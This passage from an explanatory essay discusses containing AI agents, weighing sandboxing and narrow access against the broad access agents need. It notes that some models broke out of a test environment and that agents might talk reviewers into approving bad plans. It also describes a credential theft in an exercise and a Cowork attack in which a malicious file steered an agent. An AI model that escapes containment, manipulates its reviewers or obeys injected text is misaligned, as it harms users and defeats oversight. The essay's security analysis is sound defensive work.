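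One reader objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and that human review works only if the agent can't talk people into approving a bad plan. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so the two disagree mainly about how capable agents will become. Several of OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment, so the concern about sandboxes no longer depends on that forecast.

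A more immediate difficulty is that people want agents for work that needs broad access. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that its developers get more done as a result. It expects failures to become less likely as models improve, but the damage one failure could do grows with the access. It also thinks that holding agents back sacrifices more as they take on work that once required a person or a team. Bengio and Hinton described a similar pressure, though Anthropic responds by limiting what the agent can reach, much as Lee recommends.

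Lee's advice would have prevented the theft of credentials in Anthropic's exercise, because a copy of Claude Code confined to one project could not have read them. It protects less against the Cowork attack, because that agent could already reach little more than one folder, which contained both the malicious file and the files worth stealing. An agent that sorts a person's mail has the same problem, since the inbox holds private messages and also accepts messages from strangers. Starting a new copy for each task limits how much such an agent can lose, but the task itself still combines private data with untrusted text.
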